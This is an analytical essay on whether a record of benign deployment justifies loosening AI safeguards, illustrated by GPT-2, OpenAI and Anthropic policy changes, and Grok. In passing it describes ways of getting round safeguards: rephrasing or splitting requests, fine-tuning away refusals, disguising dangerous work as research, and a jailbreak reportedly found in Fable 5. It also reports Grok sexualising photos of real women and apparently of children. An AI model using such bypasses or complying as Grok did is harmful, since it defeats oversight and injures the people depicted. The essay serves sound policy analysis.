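# Whether benign deployment experience can justify loosening AI safeguards

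## What does it mean to loosen an AI safeguard on the strength of experience?

Companies that build large AI models usually release them with safeguards, which are measures that limit what users can get from a model, such as usage rules, refusals, filters and access restrictions. Many safeguards exist because the developer fears a particular misuse. If months pass and nobody observes that misuse, the developer has a benign record and must decide whether it is a reason to loosen the safeguard. OpenAI faced an early version of this decision in 2019 with its language model GPT-2.

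### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and the model could continue a prompt with a page or so of coherent prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that it could be used for misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. The company therefore withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers set during training, whose count is a rough measure of a model's size), along with the training data and the training code. It released a version with 124 million parameters to the public.

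In its February announcement, OpenAI promised little more than further discussion in six months. It did not present a plan until May. Under this plan, called staged release, a developer publishes a family of models from small to large and uses the time between stages to see what people do with them. OpenAI released a 355-million-parameter model that month and gave the two larger ones to selected partners in AI and security research. When it released the 774-million-parameter model in August, it wrote that malicious use of that model could change the plan for the full one. At least on paper, then, bad experience with one model could stop the release of the next.

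When the full GPT-2 model came out in November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had talked about using the model for spam and phishing, but the company had found no code, documentation or instances of such misuse. It added that it could not be aware of all threats, and that motivated actors could build such a model without its help.

The strength of that finding depends on where OpenAI looked. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported that they monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They sorted possible attackers into three tiers: low-skilled people with few resources, moderately skilled programmers who might build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-sponsored hackers. Forums were a sensible place to look for the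 two lower tiers, who often talk in public. The team found some discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May and came from people with a limited grasp of the technology. The method is nearly useless for detecting the top tier. Solaiman and colleagues said their findings did not rule out misuse by such actors, and noted that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

The key quantity is the detection rate, the share of actual misuse that the developer or anyone else would notice and report. It was probably decent for misuse by amateurs, but unknown and probably low for misuse by professionals.

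The second gap was that most of the nine months of experience came from models smaller than the one OpenAI was about to publish, and OpenAI itself expected misuse to become likelier as outputs grew more reliable and coherent. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had also shown that GPT-2 could produce propaganda for four different ideologies after fine-tuning (further training on chosen texts), whether or not anyone was using it that way. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so later evidence of misuse could not undo the November decision. OpenAI seems to have had decent evidence that amateurs were not rushing to weaponise its smaller models, but not much evidence about anything else.

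Outsiders disagreed about whether the caution had been worth it. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had used a staged release for its own model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field would need precedents for handling high-stakes research and that somebody had to set them.

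### The layers of protection

OpenAI had essentially one safeguard for GPT-2, which was to withhold the model's weights. Most leading commercial models now run on the developer's own servers, so the developer can put several layers of safeguards between the model and the user.

Usage rules, the simplest layer, state what customers may do. OpenAI, for example, restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. A rule alone stops only people who obey it and people the company catches.

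Trained refusals are built into the model itself. Developers show it examples of requests to decline and reward it for declining them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that users can get around refusals by rephrasing a forbidden request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps, and that training on a few dozen harmful examples can undo them altogether. Too much refusal training produces models that decline ordinary medical questions.

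A classifier is a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and flags those in a forbidden area. The system can then block the answer, end the session, call in a human reviewer, or send the request to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests, and these mistakes are called false positives. As the Frontier Model Forum explains, a classifier that catches more bad requests tends to block more good ones too. The trade-off is worst for dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, what a model knows about pathogens can help a vaccine researcher and could help someone modify a dangerous virus.

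Access limits govern who may use a capability. Under verified access, a developer relaxes the restrictions for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that in September 2026 OpenAI planned a broad release of its model Astra but kept its full cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of testers.

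Monitoring tracks accounts over time, so it can detect patterns that no single request reveals. That same month Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that it had banned working scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, the company could not say that they had intended harm. Unlike the other layers, monitoring produces most of the evidence from which a developer compiles a record, benign or otherwise.

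Developers combine these layers because none of them is fully reliable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls this defence in depth, meaning that if one layer fails, others should prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm.

Developers increasingly use a risk rating to decide which layers of safeguards a model gets and how strict they are. A developer chooses risk categories, which are types of harm it commits to measure and guard against. It also sets thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk that require stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published such policies, nine of which used capability thresholds. The most common categories were biological weapons, cyberattack and the automation of AI research.

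OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. A model that reaches High in a category must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development. For biology, High means that the model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Help beyond what an attacker could get elsewhere is called uplift.

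A risk rating can lead a developer to tighten a model's safeguards. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. In one internal test, on flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, the larger version ran code of its own choosing in 53.5 per cent of attempts, against 31.5 per cent for its predecessor. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that the company tightened its default restrictions in response and acknowledged that this hampers some legitimate research into software flaws. Developers also assign ratings as a precaution. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition.

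These ratings rest mainly on what a model can do in tests, and a year of deployment without incident does not change a test result. But OpenAI also commits to estimating how likely severe harm is in actual deployment with the safeguards in place, and that estimate can take into account what users have done.

### Five kinds of loosening

Loosening a safeguard means making any change that allows more requests, users or capabilities, or that lowers a risk rating. The term covers at least five kinds of change.

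- Making a filter more precise while the forbidden area stays the same. Anthropic's 2026 revision of the biology filter on Claude Fable 5 cut fallbacks by about 85 per cent in testing, and virology and toxicology stayed off limits, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*.
- Shrinking the forbidden area, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it began to let its image generator depict public figures.
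- Lowering a model's risk rating. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections than it was sure the model needed, and said that it might remove or adjust them if further evaluation cleared the model.
- Dropping a risk category or raising a threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped evaluating persuasion under its framework, although its recent models had already reached "medium" there, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted.
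- Widening who gets access. The November 2019 release gave everyone a version of GPT-2 that only OpenAI's partners had been able to use since May.

The persuasion case recalls GPT-2, since mass-produced persuasion was much of what OpenAI feared in 2019. OpenAI kept some safeguards in that area, saying that it would rely on its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political use and its investigations of influence operations. But a model's score on a persuasion test would no longer oblige the company to do more.

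The first two kinds are hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose a million biology requests include 100 harmful ones, and a classifier blocks 95 of those along with 20,000 harmless requests (these numbers are invented). Retraining might reduce the harmless blocks to 3,000 while still stopping the 95. The developer could also reach 3,000 by raising the existing classifier's blocking threshold, but it might then stop only 70 of the harmful requests. Ordinary users would see the same drop in harmless requests blocked either way.

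A benign record is much more relevant to some of these five acts than to others. Justifying a more precise filter requires test results on harmful and harmless requests, and justifying a lower rating requires new capability tests. The record matters most when a developer shrinks the forbidden area or widens access, because both depend on a guess about what people will do, and the record is evidence of how people behave. Even then, the record needs to cover people similar to those whose behaviour the developer is trying to predict. Some of OpenAI's GPT-2 partners had signed a legal agreement before they got the larger models, so their good behaviour was weak evidence of how everybody else would behave.

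### Four arguments for loosening

One argument for relaxing a safeguard is that the feared harm did not appear. Developers and their critics often confuse it with three others: that the safeguard blocks too many harmless requests, that competitors already offer what it blocks, and that a better safeguard now exists. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether the developer could have made the argument on launch day, and whether it would still hold if serious misuse were discovered.

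The complaint that safeguards block harmless requests passes both tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2, it acknowledged that the restrictions would burden legitimate researchers and imposed them anyway. If someone had misused the model the next day, the burden would have been just as real, though OpenAI would have had more reason to accept it. The evidence for this complaint is a count of false positives and some idea of how much they hinder people.

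The argument from competitors concerns what a safeguard achieves when an attacker can get a similar system elsewhere. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable. That reasoning would have held even if spammers had been using the copies every day. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes a version of this reasoning, allowing the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

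A better safeguard can replace a cruder one without reducing protection, but whether it does has to be tested. GPT-2 is only a weak example of such a replacement. When OpenAI released the full model, it also published a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the model's text, and said in the same announcement that this rate was too low to rely on alone.

Only the first argument rests on a benign record. It cannot be made at launch, because there is no record yet, and a single serious incident can destroy it. It also depends on the detection rate in a way that the other three do not.

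In practice, a clean record comes alongside other reasons for loosening a safeguard. Solaiman and colleagues listed "minimal evidence of misuse" among the reasons for the final GPT-2 releases, along with the benefits people were already getting from the smaller models and what OpenAI had learned from its partners. OpenAI added that readers found the full model's text barely more credible than that of the version already public (6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale), so the last step seemed small. It is hard to say whether the company would have stopped without the clean record, or gone ahead on that record alone.

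The distinction also matters for the opposite worry, that safeguards work as a ratchet, which developers can tighten but can loosen only with much more difficulty, or not at all. A developer that gave a benign record no weight would rule out loosening a rule because nothing had happened, but it could still do so because the rule blocks too much, because rivals have made it pointless or because something better is available. Its safeguards would therefore not yet be a full ratchet.

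## On what grounds have developers relaxed content rules and refusals?

Developers have loosened many rules on everyday content since the start of 2025, so safeguards in this area can loosen as well as tighten. Records of benign deployment had little to do with these changes. The companies mostly argued that a rule blocked harmless requests, or that they no longer believed in the rule.

### OpenAI's Model Spec and ChatGPT's warnings

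OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave, in May 2024. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major revision on 12 February 2025. The revision changed the presumption about sensitive subjects so that no idea was off limits in itself, provided the model did not cause significant harm. The model was to answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully and without pushing an agenda. The revision still forbade detailed instructions for building a bomb and help with violating someone's privacy.

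OpenAI's stated reason was a principle it called intellectual freedom. It argued that AI tools increasingly shape public debate and that progress depends on a free exchange of information and perspectives.

With the revision, OpenAI published results from a test of how well its models followed each principle in the document. The test used difficult prompts that models helped to write and experts reviewed. The results were much better than those of OpenAI's best system from the previous May. OpenAI attributed the improvement mostly to better training but said some of it might come from the changed rules. The test measures only how well a model follows the rules, so a high score doesn't show that the rules are safe. OpenAI also ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and it said their comments had led to some of the changes. It mentioned lessons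 from real-world deployment too, but gave no figures on misuse.

In the same week, OpenAI removed the messages ChatGPT showed when a conversation might break the company's terms. Bangladesh Pratidin's *OpenAI removes warning messages in ChatGPT* (2025) reports that Laurentia Romaniuk, who worked on model behaviour, said the aim was to reduce "gratuitous/unexplainable denials". Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, said people should be able to use it as they saw fit, as long as they obeyed the law and did not try to harm themselves or others. Removing a warning does not by itself let any additional request through, so this barely counts as loosening, although it might embolden someone the warning would have deterred.

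Outside pressure may also have mattered. Many conservatives accused ChatGPT of political bias, and Kowatek's *OpenAI tries to ‘uncensor’ ChatGPT* describes a widely shared example in which it declined to write a poem praising Donald Trump but wrote one for Joe Biden. The practical change looked modest at first, as heise online's *Model Specs* reported that the chatbot still called flat earth and lizard people conspiracy narratives when asked about them.

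OpenAI justified the new Model Spec mainly by a change in values, and the removal of the warnings mainly by a complaint about false positives. It did not argue in either case that users had behaved well.

### Images of public figures

Six weeks later OpenAI launched image generation in ChatGPT with GPT-4o, under looser rules than before. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, explained the rules that week in a personal essay, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She wrote that OpenAI would stop refusing whole categories of sensitive requests and would try to identify those that could hurt someone in the real world.

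The clearest change was that OpenAI now allowed users to depict public figures. It set up an opt-out list because it did not want to decide who was important enough to deserve special protection. It also reconsidered what counts as offensive. Without clear guidelines, the model had refused requests to make the person in a photograph heavier or to make their eyes look more Asian, and Jang thought such refusals implied that those features were offensive. OpenAI decided against a complete ban on swastikas and other hate symbols, since they appear in educational and cultural work, and said it was still improving its methods for recognising harmful uses. When a decision was in doubt, it chose stronger protections for users under 18.

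Jang's main arguments did not rest on how people had behaved so far. She wrote that employees of an AI lab should not be the arbiters of what other people may create. She had often caught herself and her colleagues asking whether better memes were worth having if somebody could use them to hurt people, but she came to think this question was badly framed because it requires small everyday pleasures to be justified against a hypothetical worst case. She also pointed to the easily overlooked loss of things people never make because a developer feared the worst. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, had noted the relaxed rules a few days earlier (Willison, 2025), and he picked out the remark about arbiters as the one that resonated with him.

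The essay contains no misuse figures. There could hardly have been any for this product, since Jang was explaining the rules that applied from its first day. OpenAI had experience with older image generators, but that was a poor guide to what people would do once the company allowed images of public figures. Jang did make one testable claim, that OpenAI now had more precise technical means of separating harmful requests from harmless ones, but she gave no error rates.

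Competition is another possible explanation. The Decoder noted that rivals such as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, imposed fewer restrictions on images and might be putting pressure on OpenAI to do the same. Jang did not cite competition, and outsiders can't easily tell how much it influenced the decision.

Users took advantage of the looser rule at once. OpenAI claimed a million new users in one hour, and on 10 April a comment from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2025), described a flood of images of public figures with seemingly few restrictions. It added that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could. An opt-out list protects only people who have heard of it, which is a real weakness of the rule. Still, a flood of pictures of politicians includes a great deal of satire, and UTS did not count how many were deceptive or degrading.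 Without that count, the flood is poor evidence about whether the images were harmful, though it is good evidence that the old rule had been blocking such images.

The company loosened its rules mainly because its values had changed, and partly because of complaints about silly refusals. Jang expected the rules to change again, and wrote that updating them in response to real-world feedback was the point of releasing products step by step. On that view, the company learns from experience after it loosens the rules, and what it learns could lead it to tighten them again.

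### Anthropic's ban on political campaigning

Anthropic eased its political rules in two steps, and it published more field data about the results than OpenAI did in either case above.

Anthropic had always prohibited the use of Claude for political campaigning and lobbying, and *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) announced clearer definitions of both. The new *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June, banned using Claude to promote a candidate, party, issue or position, to ask for votes or donations, or to lobby officials over legislation or policy. Read literally, this would have stopped a residents' group from using Claude to draft a letter urging the council to build a bus lane.

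Anthropic also ran more than a dozen rounds of testing with outside policy experts under that rule, according to its review of the 2024 elections. The experts looked for inaccurate information and compared Claude's treatment of different candidates, among other things.

In August 2025 Anthropic relaxed its broad ban on political uses because users had told it that the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. It did not cite a quiet election year as a reason. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), the company said that the ban had been appropriate given the unknown risks of AI-generated content to democratic processes, and that these were "still prominent risks we take seriously". From 15 September 2025 it prohibited political uses only if they were deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or involved targeting voters and campaigns.

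Anthropic's argument for relaxing the rule was almost entirely about false positives. It maintained that the danger remained, and it cited no data on misuse. It also didn't say how many legitimate requests the rule had blocked, so outsiders had to take the size of the problem on trust.

In April 2026, Anthropic published results from testing its models on 300 harmful election requests, such as attempts to generate misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 per cent. The legitimate requests included writing campaign content, so refusing to write a campaign leaflet, which would have been correct two years earlier, would have counted as a mistake. The results suggest that Claude can follow the narrower rule when a request clearly falls on one side of it. They are weaker evidence of how Claude would handle an operator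 who splits a deceptive campaign into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic ran separate tests for influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to manipulate opinion through means such as fake personas.

When Anthropic announced the second step in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) on 8 October, it said it had seen state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. So its record on political misuse was not benign. Anthropic gathered its scattered rules against such activity into a new section on deceptive campaigns, which also covers building tools for them.

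Yet in the same update the company dropped another broad prohibition. The 2025 policy had barred "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", as quoted in Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026). Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026) reported that the ban was dropped because it could block harmless work, such as translating voter guides or sending ballot cure notices, which tell voters how to correct a problem with a ballot so that it counts. Deceptive targeting and the misuse of personal data remain forbidden, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* (2026).

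Anthropic both tightened and loosened its rules by redrawing them around deception. The current *Usage Policy* forbids automated calls to voters that conceal their artificial origin, fabricated endorsements, and the use of deception or intimidation to keep people from voting. A campaign that lawfully uses voter data to write an honest message for each voter no longer faces a blanket ban. Honest persuasion might also do damage if a machine tailors it to millions of people, a separate concern that translated voter guides do not address. A narrower exception for voter services would have covered the examples Engadget reported.

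Anthropic also loosened some other parts of the policy and tightened others. Rijo noted that automatically generated journalism was no longer on the list of high-risk uses, which require human review and disclosure of AI involvement. But Anthropic may now act when it suspects a violation, whereas under the old text it acted when it learned of one.

A week after the announcement, Anthropic published data much closer to a benign record. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations, which Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026) described as a random sample of US conversations from 21 to 27 September. About 0.51 per cent, which works out to roughly 1,275 conversations, concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002 per cent, or roughly 5, contained requests that violated the election rules.

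Five is a small number, and it is evidence that ordinary American users were not widely misusing Claude a year after Anthropic lifted its ban on campaign content. It is much weaker evidence about the propaganda offices, many of which presumably operate outside the United States. They don't have to use the consumer app, and one of them can do more damage in a few conversations than thousands of people asking for rude slogans. Anthropic's reports of fake-account networks are therefore consistent with its very low violation rate.

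The sample also came from a quiet week. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, 3 November, more than 5 per cent of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, ten times the September share. The company said that misuse had remained rare. That is a decent result for the 2025 loosening, which had by then been in force during a national election. It is almost no evidence about the 2026 loosening, because the new policy took effect on 12 November, nine days after Americans had voted under the old ban on targeting.

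So complaints about blocked work drove both steps. The benign record, such as it is, supports the earlier decision after the fact.

### Mental health and adult content

OpenAI's next big relaxation did involve a claim about harm, and it followed a poor safety record. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The following month OpenAI introduced parental controls and made the chatbot more cautious in conversations involving mental health.

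On 14 October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the company would again relax ChatGPT's restrictions in most cases. He acknowledged that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no mental health problems. He wrote that OpenAI could now relax them safely because it had mitigated the serious mental health issues and had new tools. He added that OpenAI would allow erotica for verified adults in December, as it extended its age checks.

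These were two decisions with different grounds. For the mental-health restrictions, Altman complained of false positives and claimed that better safeguards now existed. For erotica, he appealed to the principle of treating adult users like adults, and when people objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". One can accept or reject that principle without data, but the claim to have mitigated serious harm is a factual one, and OpenAI was in the best position to show whether it was true.

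Two weeks later, Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, argued in a New York Times essay that the company should give people evidence for its claim, not just its word. OpenAI had just estimated that in a given week about 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that meant over half a million people and over a million people. Adler objected that OpenAI had not compared these estimates with figures from earlier months, so nobody could tell whether anything had improved. He wanted it to report such figures on a regular schedule.

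Adler seems right about this, because a single measurement cannot establish a decline. These percentages also describe how many distressed people use ChatGPT. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will have many distressed users however well it behaves, so the thing to measure is how often it makes matters worse. OpenAI came closer to measuring that when it reported that an update had cut responses falling short of its own standards by 65 to 80 per cent. This was evidence that the safeguard had improved, although OpenAI set the standard and reported the results itself, and better answers in an evaluation do not establish that fewer people come to harm.

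OpenAI had planned to allow erotica in December 2025 but postponed it to the first quarter of 2026. In March, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. Meanwhile, OpenAI was still adding protections. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published on 27 February, it said that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, and that more than 900 million people now used ChatGPT each week.

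Altman's announcement based the loosening of mental-health restrictions on false positives and an improved safeguard that outsiders could not properly check, and it based the plan to allow erotica on a change of values. No record of benign deployment supported either change.

### What loose rules produced on Grok

The evidence from deployment was very different when xAI let its chatbot Grok alter photographs of real people. xAI had promoted Grok as less restricted than its rivals, and in 2025 the company added a "spicy" mode for racier material to its image generator. In late December 2025, users of X, the social network where many people use Grok, began replying to photographs of women with requests that Grok put them in bikinis or remove their clothes. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly.

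Within weeks, outsiders had estimated how many sexualised images Grok had produced. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, or roughly 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The New York Times looked at almost the same days and estimated that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images were sexualised images of women. Some users will have asked for pictures of themselves or of invented people, so neither figure is a count of victims.

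xAI responded quickly too, tightening a safeguard in about two weeks because of experience. On 9 January it restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. Three days later Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation. Within another few days xAI said it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing.

Researchers could find this harm because it was very common and happened in public, which made the detection rate about as high as it ever gets. A sample of 20,000 images was more than enough, since even one harmful image in a thousand would have produced about 20 examples. Researchers could also collect the images without asking xAI for anything.

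In hindsight, this is somewhat reassuring about OpenAI's image rules of March 2025. ChatGPT's pictures are private until somebody shares them, so outsiders could not have sampled them in the same way. But if its users had been digitally undressing millions of strangers, the victims and the press would very probably have noticed within weeks. This reassurance does not extend to the harms that worried Adler, which develop in private conversations and may be discovered only when a family reads the transcripts.

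## On what grounds have safeguards against catastrophic misuse been relaxed?

A developer that loosens its rules on images will probably hear within weeks if it has made a mistake. It may not find out for years that its model helped someone with a biological weapon, because that person has every reason to keep quiet and may need years to use the help. Developers have still loosened some of their safeguards against such misuse. Anthropic did so openly in 2026 and gave its reasons. OpenAI reportedly lowered a risk rating in 2025, but its reasons are unknown.

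### The biology block on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. A small group of vetted organisations got the same model, named Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic set the biology and chemistry classifiers so broadly that they caught most requests in those fields. On earlier models, it had blocked only a narrow range of questions related to biological weapons.

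Anthropic gave two reasons for no longer trusting the narrow filter. It was concerned about well-resourced attackers seeking help with very risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the shell of a simple virus that carries gene therapies into cells. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models without training for the task. That skill could help both gene therapists and somebody trying to design a dangerous virus.

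According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched with a filter it knew to be too broad because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quoted Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, as saying it was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch.

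Anthropic also said on launch day that it hoped to narrow the filter as soon as possible. It therefore announced the loosening, and its reason for it, before it had any record of how people used the model.

The filter was unpopular. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the over-blocking had become a running joke and that one observer complained the model would not explain how babies are made. Some users reported that harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task.

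Anthropic announced the narrower filter on 7 August. It trains its classifiers using a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content to allow and block. Anthropic rewrote these rules to specify in much more detail which harmless uses are exempt, and asked internal and external experts for comments. It then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful content and dual-use research.

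This revision cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's testing. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and it could give doctors more support. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that this routing left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development, which it planned to serve through verified access.

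None of this reasoning relies on a benign record. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about 40 days, because Anthropic had suspended it for part of June, so there was little record to rely on. Anthropic also had not become less worried about misuse. It wrote in the August announcement that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, and it cited the US intelligence community's view that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes.

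Deployment may still have helped by showing which harmless questions the filters block. Anthropic keeps traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, and in June it said one purpose was to reduce false positives. Forty days of real questions are plenty for finding such errors, but far too few to find out whether a state weapons programme is interested in the models.

The August post doesn't include the number of dangerous requests that the old classifier would have blocked and the new one lets through, which is the main gap in the case for the update. The 85 per cent figure can't substitute for that number, because dangerous requests are presumably such a small share of all fallbacks that missing every one of them would barely change the percentage.

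The missing number matters because Anthropic loosened the filter by shrinking its safety margin. This margin consists of requests close to the prohibited material that are very likely harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway. Anthropic warned that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and a well-disguised request is likely to fall within the margin. A more accurate classifier needs a smaller margin, so the change may not have reduced safety. To show that, Anthropic would have to publish how often the old and new classifiers miss disguised requests.

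In August, Anthropic described the 85 per cent as the fall in all biology-related fallbacks, but in September its *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the same figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both descriptions could be accurate if such requests made up nearly all the fallbacks, but the September one provides even less evidence about how the filter performs on dangerous requests.

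The protection also depends on the model that takes over when the filter triggers. By August, Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology with the newer Opus 5, which it said could help a malicious user less than Fable 5 could. The difference may be small for some kinds of knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version of the model reports a multiple-choice virology test on which Opus 5 scored 0.55, Mythos 5 scored 0.59, and human experts averaged 0.221. On an older version of the test, Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5. Sending a user to Opus 5 probably does more to limit long research projects than to withhold facts about viruses. Presumably the narrow filter on weapons questions still applies when Opus 5 responds.

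The broad filter also went further than Anthropic's thresholds required. The company has one biology threshold for models that could help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and a higher one for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. It treated Mythos 5 as having reached the first but not the second, though it called this a much less clear judgement than for previous models. Because it had chosen the broad filter as an extra precaution, it could narrow the filter without lowering any rating.

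On balance, the August update looks reasonable. The most dangerous fields stayed blocked, and answering a question about a blood test reveals little that could be misused, whichever model answers it. Users could already get such answers from the fallback model, so the update mostly gave them better ones. But the case for it depends on Anthropic's assurance that the new classifier still catches what it should.

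### The suspension and return of Fable 5

Fable 5 was unavailable for part of June because the US government intervened. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to withhold Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from non-US citizens. Anthropic couldn't tell who was a citizen, so it suspended access for everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the government reportedly acted because Amazon had discovered a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. The jailbreak allowed Fable 5 to search for weaknesses in software, which its filters were supposed to prevent.

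Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and gave no more help with malicious activity than other publicly available models did. This argument from competitors does not seem to have been enough to get the models back. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after working with Anthropic on a system that the company said could detect and block jailbreak attempts with high accuracy. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had helped to analyse and approve the model. He reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity.

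A benign record could not have contributed to this decision, because none could accumulate while the models were switched off. The government had imposed the restriction over a particular defect, so it could ask whether Anthropic had fixed it, a question testers can answer in days. A published success rate for the new system would have been more useful to outsiders than the phrase "high accuracy".

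### Vulnerability discovery on Fable 5.1

Less than three months after the suspension, Anthropic allowed some of the activity that had reportedly provoked it. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, lets anyone search for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use to break into a system) in source code, the human-readable text that programmers write. Users still cannot search compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute commercial software. Anthropic also continued to block exploit generation (creating working attacks from known flaws) and penetration testing (attacking a system to test its defences).

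Anthropic said that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Elsewhere in the announcement it described this as 60 per cent fewer false positives, and attributed the drop partly to vulnerability discovery now being allowed. But fewer interventions are not the same as fewer false positives, because blocking a search for vulnerabilities was correct under the old rules and became a mistake only when Anthropic changed them.

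So the fall comes from both a more precise filter and a smaller forbidden area, and the announcement does not separate their effects. The greater precision showed in Anthropic's tests, where Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less purely defensive work, such as fixing known flaws and responding to attacks, than Fable 5 did.

Anthropic justified narrowing its restrictions by considering who benefits from each skill. Defenders usually have a program's source code, while an attacker may have only the binary. This distinction is sensible, but it works less well for the open-source software that much of the internet runs on, because attackers can read that code as easily as defenders can.

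The results in the system card provide a better argument. In one test, models had to find a flaw in up-to-date open-source software and then turn it into an attack. Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards, found at least a crash in 78.7 per cent of trials, against 79.4 per cent for Opus 5. Anthropic already let the general public use Opus 5 to search source code. If the test is a fair guide, allowing the same on Fable 5.1 therefore seems to have given attackers little that they couldn't already get.

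The two models differed much more in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Mythos 5.1 reached the highest grade of attack on 17 targets and Opus 5 on 4. Given crashes that an earlier model had found in Firefox, Mythos 5.1 built a working exploit in 98 per cent of trials and Opus 5 in about 52 per cent. Anthropic kept exploit generation behind the filter, so the filter still covers roughly the work where the stronger model would add most. This supports the change much better than a few months of Opus 5 use without incident would have. One weakness is that the first test counts any crash as a find, even though some flaws are far more useful to an attacker than others.

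Anthropic also reported that Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged every example in a test of harmful cybersecurity requests, a kind of figure its biology post didn't include. But as with OpenAI's test of its Model Spec, this result shows only that the classifiers enforce Anthropic's own rules, which no longer forbid searching source code.

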